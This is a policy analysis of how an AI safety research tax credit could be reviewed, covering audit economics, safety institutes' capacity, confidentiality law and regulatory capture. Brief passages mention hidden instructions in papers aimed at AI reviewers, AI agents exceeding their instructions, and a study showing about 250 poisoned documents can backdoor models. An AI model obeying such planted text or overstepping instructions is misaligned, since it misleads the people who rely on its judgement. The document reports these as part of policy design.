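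Finding qualified reviewers is the harder problem. Section 48C reviewers spend roughly 35 to 49 hours on each application. At that rate, reviewing 100 projects would take up to 4,900 hours, or about three people working full-time for a year. An AI safety credit might therefore need only a small team, but every member would have to understand the field.

Companies would also spend money on applying. If an application took 110 hours, the IRS's estimate for Section 48C, and staff time cost $200 an hour, each application would cost $22,000, and 100 would cost $2.2 million. An expense of $22,000 is small beside a $1 million credit, but it is most of the credit for a start-up claiming $30,000.

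A review between the claim and the payment delays the payment, while one before the claim need not. At 10% annual interest, a three-month wait would cost a company about $24,000 on a $1 million credit. Delay does more harm when a company will not start work without an answer. An eight-week wait is tolerable for most research projects, but a seven-month funding round could outlast the model that Matrix wanted to study.

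### How companies would respond

The example unrealistically assumes that the same 100 projects apply under every system. Compulsory review would deter some hopeless claims. If 20 of the 50 ineligible projects never applied, wrongful payments would fall from $7.5 million to $4.5 million. But if the paperwork also deterred 10 eligible projects, companies would miss out on $10 million of credit, more than the amount the scientists wrongly refused, and nobody would record it as an error.

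The example also leaves out penalties. Under the 17% audit rate, a company that knowingly claims for an ineligible project can expect $881,000. A penalty of 20% of the credit would reduce that by only $24,000, because auditors catch few of these claims. The penalty would have to exceed $7.4 million before the company could expect to lose money by claiming. Penalties that large would deter honest companies from claiming for borderline projects, which auditors sometimes refuse by mistake.

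Companies would also redesign their projects to pass, sometimes in ways the government wanted. For example, Matrix might improve its research by adding the comparisons that Project B (its training method for reducing harmful answers) needed to show a real safety benefit. Advisors in Canada encourage this kind of change. The Canada Revenue Agency says their written decisions may include recommendations for future applications.

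Other companies would change only how they describe their projects. If this cut the scientists' accuracy on ineligible projects from 85% to 70%, wrongful payments under compulsory review would double to $15 million. The approval rate would also rise if companies improved their research, so the agency would have to check what work they did to find out why it rose.

### Studies of pre-approval and take-up

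No published study appears to have measured how many correct and incorrect decisions each system produces. Researchers have instead asked whether pre-approval weakens the effect of a tax incentive on research spending.

Blandinières and Steinbrenner (2021) pooled two sets of earlier estimates in *How Does the Evolution of R&D Tax Incentives Schemes Impact Their Effectiveness?* The first set had 227 estimates, from 21 publications, of how research spending changes when tax relief lowers its price. The second had 502 estimates from 28 publications, many of which compared companies that did and did not benefit from a tax incentive or a change to one.

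To compare such different results, they converted each one into a partial correlation:

partial correlation = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df (degrees of freedom) roughly reflects how much data the researchers had. Blandinières and Steinbrenner then tested whether the relationship was weaker in schemes that required pre-approval and found no sign that it was.

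This is less reassuring than it sounds. In the first set, the average correlation between the price of research and the amount companies do was −0.202 without pre-approval, after adjusting for some other differences between schemes. It is negative because companies do more research when the price falls. Pre-approval weakened the correlation by only 0.015, but the standard error was 0.093, so the data are compatible with pre-approval eliminating nearly all of the effect or nearly doubling it. In the second set, pre-approval was associated with a stronger effect, which Blandinières and Steinbrenner prudently did not treat as a benefit. That evidence came mostly from Norway, with the rest from Mexico and Taiwan.

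Blandinières and Steinbrenner's study counts France as having no pre-approval, so it tests compulsory approval, not optional rulings such as the rescrit. Even the classification of countries is uncertain, since HMRC lists Japan as requiring pre-approval and the study does not. The study also found no harm from caps on what each company can receive, as in Germany, but this finding doesn't cover a fixed pot that companies compete for.

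Other cited studies help explain why companies don't claim. In Spain, the main barriers were not knowing about the credit, the complexity of applying and the fear of attracting a tax inspection. Companies that had learned how to claim tended to keep claiming. A safety credit with a long first application might therefore lose many companies at the start, even if later applications were easy.

Compulsory approval worked much worse in South Africa, where companies have needed approval since 2012 before they can claim the tax deduction for research. BusinessLIVE's *Ten years later, are tax incentives for research working?* (2016) reports that applications fell from 311 in 2013 to 92 in the year to September 2016, and that companies were waiting more than three years for an answer. According to the news site IOL, the Treasury reported that claims for the deduction fell by 70% in 2012/13 and 38%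 in 2013/14. A team of government and industry representatives blamed the decline on delays and backlogs.

These figures have no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. Still, a three-year wait is damaging in itself because, at 10% interest, a $1 million credit paid three years late is worth about $751,000. In the invented example, a three-year delay would cost the 42.5 correctly approved projects about $10.6 million in total, more than the value of all the wrongly refused credits.

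The backlog was avoidable. By May 2017 the science department had cut its backlog of 2012–2015 applications from 900 to 37, according to BusinessLIVE's *Science and technology almost eliminates backlog for tax breaks* (2017). Norway, which also requires approval, was processing about 6,000 applications in a couple of weeks. Reviewers working that fast cannot have studied each project for long, so Norway may have gained speed by accepting more mistakes.

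Audits can reduce take-up too. Tax Adviser's *R&D changes risk discouraging genuine innovation* (2025) reports that the number of British small and medium-sized companies claiming for the first time fell by 45% in 2022–23, to 7,230, as HMRC increased its checks. The Association of Taxation Technicians believes that some of the companies that didn't claim were eligible. Nobody knows how many, so it is unclear whether tougher audits reduced errors overall or replaced wrongful claims with eligible companies failing to claim, which is harder to detect.

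### Paying for safety research or for a safe plan

Economists have also modelled a different kind of certificate, for a company's whole safety plan instead of a single project. The starting point is a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, in which developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

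performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more powerful. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. If its safety score is s, its chance of avoiding a disaster is s / (1 + s). In the main version, a disaster caused by any developer hurts all of them and eliminates the prize.

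payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × cost of disaster − spending on computing power

A general subsidy can reduce safety in this model. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing power, its safety score is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the score rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 but falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β.

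*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work with Emery-Xu and Trager, compares three more targeted policies. The first subsidises only safety research. Under the second, a third party audits each developer's spending plan, and developers whose plans meet a safety threshold get a subsidy on all their spending. The third penalises developers that miss the threshold. All three usually promote safety better than a general subsidy, and the two threshold policies can achieve more safety at a lower cost than the first.

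The payoff formula suggests that subsidised safety research, by making a disaster less likely, makes winning more valuable and so gives every developer a reason to spend more on performance. A threshold limits how far this spending can erode safety. Developers might even welcome a penalty, since each would know that its rivals could not gain by skimping on safety.

An ordinary safety credit resembles the subsidy for safety research. Matrix could hold valid certificates for Projects A, B and C and still release a dangerous model. The modelling therefore favours paying for the level of safety a company reaches, and is little help in choosing who should review individual projects. Paying for a safety level requires an auditor who can tell whether a plan meets the threshold, but researchers do not yet agree on how to measure safety.

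The 2023 model makes the strong assumptions that computing power is the only input, that developers make all their choices at once and know each other's circumstances, and that nobody can enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues could not solve it with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's strategy until none could gain by changing it, and they tested their claims at selected parameter values. They describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

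They found that a modest general subsidy for a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals can reduce overall safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A credit restricted to safety research should carry less of this risk, but if the total is capped, it would still help some competing developers and not others.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a different market, in which one company provides an AI model to businesses that bear costs when it is unsafe. The provider invests in safety because those businesses will pay more for a safer model. Subsidies increase this investment but require public money. If Matrix's customers are like those businesses, some of the tax credit for Project B would pay for work Matrix already had good reason to do.

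### Which system suits which claim

Compulsory scientific review suits the large claims of the biggest developers. There would be few such claims, a mistake on any one could cost $1 million or more, and the review would cost little by comparison. Project A, the interpretability tool, is a good candidate because Matrix could get an answer before committing its engineers. The law should set a firm deadline for the review, given the delays in South Africa.

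A voluntary ruling makes more sense for a small company. The company can ask about the one project it is unsure of and self-assess the rest, with random audits to catch companies that never ask. HMRC has considered the simpler option of refusing relief below a minimum level of spending, because small claims contain more errors. Its scheme for small and medium-sized companies had a £25,000 minimum when it began in 2000. A similar minimum could exclude independent AI safety researchers whose projects cost very little.

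Audit works best where the rule is clear but the facts emerge only later. In Project C, the automated red-teaming system, for example, an auditor could use the computing logs at the end of the year to separate new experiments from routine runs.

A competitive pot is the weakest choice for borderline research because companies would bear the cost of a full review and still not know whether an eligible project would be funded. Such a pot is defensible when the legislature has a fixed sum to spend and wants particular kinds of research, but a grant programme could serve the same purpose without involving the tax system.

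## Whether AI safety institutes have the mandate, staff and access

Compulsory scientific review would need reviewers who understand AI safety, and a tax authority would struggle to recruit them. Several governments already employ such people in AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks. No institute appears to have the power to certify research for a tax credit. The British institute has enough staff to start on a small scheme, and the American one has far less money.

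### What the institutes may do now

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 to examine, evaluate and test new types of AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for research grants. DSIT, the science department that housed AISI until 2026, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

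A new government abolished that department in 2026. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, one peer warns that such reorganisations take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". HM Treasury still promises AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over what period.

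AISI has no statutory basis and can access unreleased models only because developers agree to it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator and lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards laboratory NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the bill's cap on hiring technical experts, but withdrew both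 amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CAISI's director left in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded the American government's role in testing AI models, but developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST and the Treasury among the agencies with duties under the order. The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains, so some of the government's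 testing expertise will develop outside CAISI. When a further order and an industry accord followed in September, the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The June order deals with finished models and cybersecurity, so it does not help CAISI judge research spending. Proposals in Congress go further on testing. Obernolte and Lori Trahan are drafting a federal framework that would combine CAISI's legal status with safety rules for advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposed framework that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. CAISI could not block a model under this framework, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

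Unlike the other institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU does not collect corporation tax, so a French or German safety credit would depend on national law, and the Commission might also have to approve it as state aid.

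Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, mostly carries out and funds research. Japan's is part of a government agency for information technology and publishes guidance on testing. Singapore's is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. None of the three can penalise a developer.

| Institute | Legal basis | Funding | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government office, no statute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary testing, research, grants |
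| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of NIST, no statute of its own | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | No current figure found | Voluntary testing, standards |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | About €46.5 million at the start | More than 125 in 2025 | Enforcement, guidance, evaluation |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Part of a federal department, no statute | C$50 million over five years | No figure found | Research, grants |
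| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a government agency, no statute of its own | No figure found | A few dozen in 2025 | Guidance, testing methods |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University research centre | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | No figure found | Research, testing methods |

### Testing a model and judging a research plan

AISI's published tests show what its staff do well. In May 2026 it reported the length of the cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete. Such a test needs a set of tasks, an estimate of how long each would take a skilled person, and repeated runs to find the longest tasks that a model usually finishes. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well above that trend. Doubling every five months means growing about 5.3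 times a year.

People who can produce that result could check much of the evidence for Project B, Matrix's training method for reducing harmful answers. They could rerun the before-and-after tests, look for signs that the model had merely learned to refuse more often, and notice if Matrix had chosen an easy benchmark. They would also be good judges of Project C, the automated red-teaming system, since AISI itself attacks models' safeguards.

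Reviewing a plan for Project A, the interpretability tool, would take different skills because there would be no tool to test yet. The reviewer would have to know what other laboratories had published, decide whether a competent specialist could already solve the problem, and judge whether the proposed experiments could answer the question. AISI does some of this when it chooses the best grant proposals, but certifying a project means applying a legal test. Institute staff would need training in that test, as Canada's advisors do.

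The institutes also don't cover everything a safety credit might. AISI's examples of its research include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and human influence, but not data privacy or fairness, two of the eight fields in the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Expertise in testing would not settle that disagreement, so AISI's scientists would need a definition from the legislature.

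A government could test how well the skills transfer by giving the same files to institute scientists and experienced research tax reviewers. The tax reviewers might well be more consistent in judging whether a project was research, and the scientists in judging whether it served safety.

### A decision that binds the tax authority

Under current law, HMRC could ignore a letter from AISI approving Project A, and the IRS could ignore one from CAISI. Either institute could give advice now, but its certificate would be binding only if the law changed.

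Britain's tax relief for films is an existing model for such a law. A film must pass a cultural test, scored on points, before its producer can claim. The British Film Institute assesses the application and advises, a minister issues the certificate, and HMRC then checks the costs. A producer whose film is refused can go to the High Court. The United States has a similar system for historic buildings. The National Park Service certifies that a renovation respects the building's character, the IRS checks the spending, and an owner can appeal a refusal within the Park Service.

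Neither scheme requires anyone to judge experimental science, but their legal procedures would also work for AI safety research. A statute would have to name the decision-maker, restrict the certificate to the research and safety questions, set a deadline and provide an appeal. The appeal would be the hardest part to design. If a court can hear the scientific evidence afresh, Matrix has a real chance to get a mistake corrected, but the case may take years and the outcome may depend on which experts testify, as in *Get Onbord*. A court that only checks whether the institute followed a fair procedure would be quicker but would leave most scientific mistakes uncorrected. A second examination by a new expert, which France offers, could come before either kind of appeal.

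Without a special appeal route, a dispute over one project might end up in two courts. An American company would probably have to challenge CAISI's refusal to certify the project in a federal district court and dispute the wages it claimed in the Tax Court. A British company would ask the High Court to review AISI's refusal and appeal HMRC's view of the costs to the tribunal.

### Access to tax and research records

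British law makes it fairly easy for HMRC to consult an outside scientist. Section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids HMRC officials to disclose information they hold for their work, but it allows disclosures that serve HMRC's functions or that the taxpayer agrees to. Deciding a research claim is one of those functions, so HMRC could send Project A's file to AISI for an opinion. Anyone who acts on HMRC's behalf has the same duty of secrecy, and an unlawful disclosure that identifies a taxpayer is punishable by up to two years in prison. This duty would probably cover an AISI scientist who advised HMRC, but it might not cover one who issued AISI's own certificates, in which case Parliament would have to extend it.

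American law is stricter about who can see a tax return. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps returns and related information confidential, but one of its many exceptions lets the IRS share information with people who provide services for tax administration. Congress narrowed that exception in 2019, so outsiders may now receive records that the IRS obtains in an examination only to give it "expert evaluation and assistance". CAISI scientists reviewing Project A would seem to fit that description. Unauthorised disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

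Matrix could also send its research file straight to the institute, as companies do in France and Germany. The file would then not be a tax record, at least until the institute forwarded it, so other laws would have to protect it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information. In Britain, AISI would rely on the general law of confidence and on exemptions from freedom of information requests, some of which do not apply if disclosure is in the public interest. A developer with an unpublished training method might find the British protections too weak. The certifier would not need the payroll records in either country, so the tax authority would not have to share them.

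Reviewers would also learn things they might not be allowed to use or share. Under Canada's test, a rival's secret solution does not count as available knowledge, so a reviewer who had read it in the rival's file would have to ignore it when judging another company's project. If a file revealed that a model had dangerous abilities, a strict secrecy rule could stop the reviewer from telling colleagues who test models for such abilities. The legislature could allow these warnings in serious cases, but companies would then be more guarded in what they wrote.

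### How many reviewers a credit would need

Nobody knows how many companies would claim, so the estimate below rests on invented assumptions. Two reviewers each spend three days on a project, reading the file, searching earlier work, interviewing the team and writing up their reasons. A quarter of projects, roughly the share of papers on which the NeurIPS committees disagreed, go to a third reviewer for three more days. One project in five is re-examined after a refusal, which takes another three days. Checking for changes takes one day per project.

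days per project = (2 × 3) + (0.25 × 3) + (0.2 × 3) + 1 = 8.35

A full-time reviewer has about 180 days a year for reviews after holidays, training and keeping up with the field. Each reviewer costs $250,000 a year, including overheads.

| Projects a year | Reviewer-days | Full-time reviewers | As a share of 100 technical staff at AISI | Cost | As a share of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
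| 100 | 835 | 4.6 | 5% | $1.2 million | 12% |
| 500 | 4,175 | 23 | 23% | $5.8 million | 58% |
| 2,000 | 16,700 | 93 | 93% | $23.2 million | 232% |

A credit limited to the main developers might produce about 100 projects. Britain would have close to the number in the middle row if 1% of the 55,325 research claims by small and medium-sized companies for 2022–23 included one AI safety project. The bottom row is plausible if the law covers fairness and data privacy, because thousands of ordinary software companies do some work on those.

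AISI could handle 100 projects without much disruption. For 500, it would have to assign nearly a quarter of its technical staff or hire more. The strain would be greater than that suggests, because a specialist in cyber attacks cannot necessarily judge alignment research. If only 30 of its 100 technical staff could do the job, 500 projects would occupy more than three-quarters of those 30. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, already warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

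Under one proposal for firms that test AI systems, AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of certifiers and laboratories, would approve the firms that met them. A safety credit could work the same way: AISI would set the criteria and approved firms would assess the claims. That would reduce AISI's workload, but most of those firms would also be seeking work from the companies whose claims they assessed.

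CAISI could not review 500 projects on its 2026 budget without neglecting its other duties. But if the credits were $1 million each, they would total $500 million, and reviewing them would cost only about 1.2% of that. A legislature funding the credits could also afford the reviewers, provided it paid for them separately.

Deadlines would increase the number of staff needed. If all 500 requests arrived just before an annual cut-off and the law required answers within three months, or about 60 working days, the initial reviews and third readings alone would need 56 people. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a compulsory model testing requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish the tests on time. Certification and testing would also compete for the same staff, and testing a dangerous new model would rightly take priority over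 reviewing a tax credit request.

### AI-assisted review and AI-written files

Tax authorities mostly use AI to choose what to examine. In 2023 the IRS announced that it had used AI to help select 75 of the largest American partnerships for audit. Selection can go badly wrong, as it did in the Netherlands, where the privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using whether applicants were Dutch citizens as an input to a self-learning risk model for childcare benefit applications. No tax authority appears to have published a test of how accurately AI classifies projects as research.

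AI should help most with searching earlier work, because a language model can check thousands of papers in the time a person takes to read a few. It could also compare the dates in the research plan with the experiment logs. Suppose this cuts each reading of a file from three days to two:

days per project = (2 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.2 × 2) + 1 = 5.9

For 500 projects, the institute would then need 16 reviewers instead of 23. But AI also makes it easier to apply. If companies used it to write up more of their routine work as plausible research plans and applications rose by half, to 750, the institute would need 25 reviewers. It would need more than the original 23 if applications rose by more than about 42%.

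An increase of that size is quite possible. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited lead researchers to six grant applications a year because AI had made them so easy to write. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. A safety credit could discourage bulk applications with a fee or a limit per company. Interviews would also help, because an engineer who only signed an AI-written account of an experiment may not be able to explain why it failed.

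Applicants may also try to influence the software. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers, for example, to give only positive comments. An institute would have to strip hidden text from files and keep a person responsible for every decision.

Confidentiality limits which AI tools reviewers could use, because many of the best models belong to companies that would claim the credit. Matrix would not want a rival's system to process its research plan, and the institute should not want Matrix's own model to assess it. AISI has priority access to public supercomputers and could run a downloadable model there, cut off from the internet. It could search the literature separately, using questions that reveal nothing confidential. Keeping the two tasks separate matters because AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Narayan told Parliament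 that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents over the summer of 2026.

### Advice or a binding decision

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be independent of ministers but not a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The same worry applies to tax certificates. A company that had just lost a $1 million credit might be less willing to show AISI its next model, and AISI has no legal power to insist. Having AISI advise the tax authority instead of issuing certificates would also be quicker to arrange, and the tax authority could overrule a weak opinion.

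The tax authority may not ask for advice, and French auditors usually don't. Matrix also could not plan around an opinion on Project A that an auditor was free to reject three years later.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Parliament to turn AISI into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. It proposes the same for the American institute, which it would move out of the Commerce Department. Developers could then no longer refuse the institutes access to their models, but the proposal goes far beyond what a tax credit needs. A certifier only decides whether a company gets money for a project, so Matrix could carry on with Project A after being refused a certificate, whereas a regulator could stop it from releasing a model. A government could therefore reject ControlAI's proposal and still make safety certificates binding.

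The film scheme is a possible model for getting a binding decision without making AISI responsible for it. AISI's scientists would write an opinion on each project, and a separate office would issue the certificate, hear initial complaints and defend the decision in court. The tax authority would have to request an opinion on every large claim and accept the certificate. Developers who were refused the credit would still know that AISI's opinion was the reason, so some of the damage to trust would remain. But AISI would not spend time on litigation, and the office could consult university experts when AISI was busy or knew too little about the field.

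## Conflicts of interest, capture and the safeguards against them

Even if a separate office issued the certificates, AISI's scientists would be judging companies that they rely on for access to unreleased models. This is a conflict of interest, a tie or second duty that gives a certifier a reason to favour or disfavour a claimant. If a conflict affects only one case, for example because a reviewer of Project A (the interpretability tool) owns shares in Matrix, the institute can solve the problem by giving the file to somebody else.

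Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the firms it should be judging. It usually takes years and can happen without anybody breaking a rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's view that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that capture often works through industry's greater expertise, its power over the agenda and the movement of staff between industry and regulators. AI developers are well placed to gain such influence because the technology changes quickly and they know far more about it than officials do.

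A disclosure form would reveal a reviewer's shareholdings, but not whether an institute's staff had slowly come to define safety research as whatever the largest developers were already doing.

### Ties between the institutes and developers

Because developers give AISI and CAISI access to their models voluntarily, reviewers there could feel pressure to please them. Suppose AISI's reviewers conclude that Project B, the training method for reducing harmful answers, is routine while their colleagues are negotiating early access to Matrix's next model. Refusing the credit would save the government $1 million, but AISI might lose several weeks of testing. Private evaluators have the same problem. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that some of the strongest independent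 groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". There appears to be no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding to protect its access, though outsiders would struggle to detect this.

The field is also very small. In 2018 three OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having AI systems debate each other so a human judge could spot false claims. Irving later became chief scientist of the British institute, Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one, and Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic.

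People move from government to industry too. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Nothing suggests that any of these people acted improperly, but a reviewer who hopes to work for Matrix in two years has a reason to be lenient with the company now.

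Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at leading AI laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law would bring industry researchers into CAISI on temporary postings, but Khan points out that it includes no specific rules to control the resulting conflicts of interest.

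Money and joint research create further ties. AISI's Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under control, opened in July 2025. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so companies that might claim a safety credit were helping to fund the institute's grants. It would also be awkward for AISI to refuse a certificate to a start-up it had funded, since the refusal could suggest that the grant had been a mistake.

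In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a useful joint study showing that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. If Anthropic claimed a tax credit for its share of such a project, AISI would be certifying research it had helped produce.

An institute may also prefer its own ideas. AISI's alignment researchers have worked on debate, which Irving helped to invent. A scientist who has spent years on one approach could easily underrate a company's project like the interpretability tool, or overrate a weak one on debate.

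Ministers often want investment from the AI companies whose claims their technical agencies would assess. The British government's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered possible investment in data centres and closer technical work with the AI Security Institute. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Staff who defend American AI companies abroad have a conflict of interest when they also judge those companies' claims for tax credits.

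### What research on capture adds

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are opinions about how capture happens and don't measure how much of it there is, but they suggest that banning share ownership would not prevent the most widely recognised forms of influence.

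The choice of methods is one such route. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. A tax certifier would need the same rules. If Matrix had helped to write the benchmark that reviewers used for Project B, it might have designed both the method and the test around the same narrow idea of harm.

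Public consultation on the certifier's guidelines would help but would not give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American regulations and found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. A large developer could pay staff to comment on every revision of the guidelines, while an academic critic might have time to comment on only one.

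### When companies depend on the institute

Certification would also give the institute power over developers. If the team that tests Matrix's models also decided whether to approve $3 million of credits for Projects A, B and C, Matrix might feel unable to refuse the team access to its models. It might also accept the team's advice about an unrelated product, or drop research that the team's scientists disliked.

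A legislature that wants developers to give institutes access to their models in return for a credit should say so in the law and limit what the institutes can demand. Some people would welcome an unspoken bargain, since the institutes need access and companies that take public money can reasonably face conditions. But it would leave companies guessing what was expected of them, and it would favour large developers over start-ups that have no advanced model to offer.

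The problem would be worse during a dispute like the one Hadfield describes in the Washington Examiner. In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newly released Fable 5 model on national security grounds, which Anthropic contested. If CAISI had been deciding on Anthropic's tax credits that month, a refusal could have looked like punishment and an approval like part of a settlement.

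### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to keep assessors honest comes from pollution control. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. At most of the factories considered here, a private auditor chosen and paid by the factory took the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the pollution audit system already had several ordinary safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

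These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

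1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

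Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.

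Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. A higher fee does little if a plant can still pay for a good result that nobody checks, and checks are less effective if a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more clients.

The findings apply most directly to private certifiers. A government institute would not take fees from Matrix for each certificate, but it would still need Matrix's cooperation to test models, even if reviewers were assigned at random.

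Paying reviewers for accuracy would also work badly for research. Engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but honest reviewers of Project B may disagree, as the NeurIPS committees often did. If reviewers earned more for matching a second reader, they would learn to guess the majority view, and unconventional projects would suffer. Repeat reviews could still reveal patterns, such as first reviewers consistently treating one developer more leniently than second reviewers do.

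### Delegated aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises selected engineers at American aircraft manufacturers to check on its behalf that their employers' designs meet its safety rules. It does this because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' own staff know the aircraft best. AI developers could make the same argument for certifying their own research.

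Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, and that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, which the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

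The FAA also delegated more to Boeing as the project went on, from about a third of the aircraft's certification plans at first to nearly nine-tenths by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Each of these steps could seem reasonable to an overworked agency, which makes capture hard to notice from the inside.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the members of these company units and by penalising interference with them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against members, for example through their pay.

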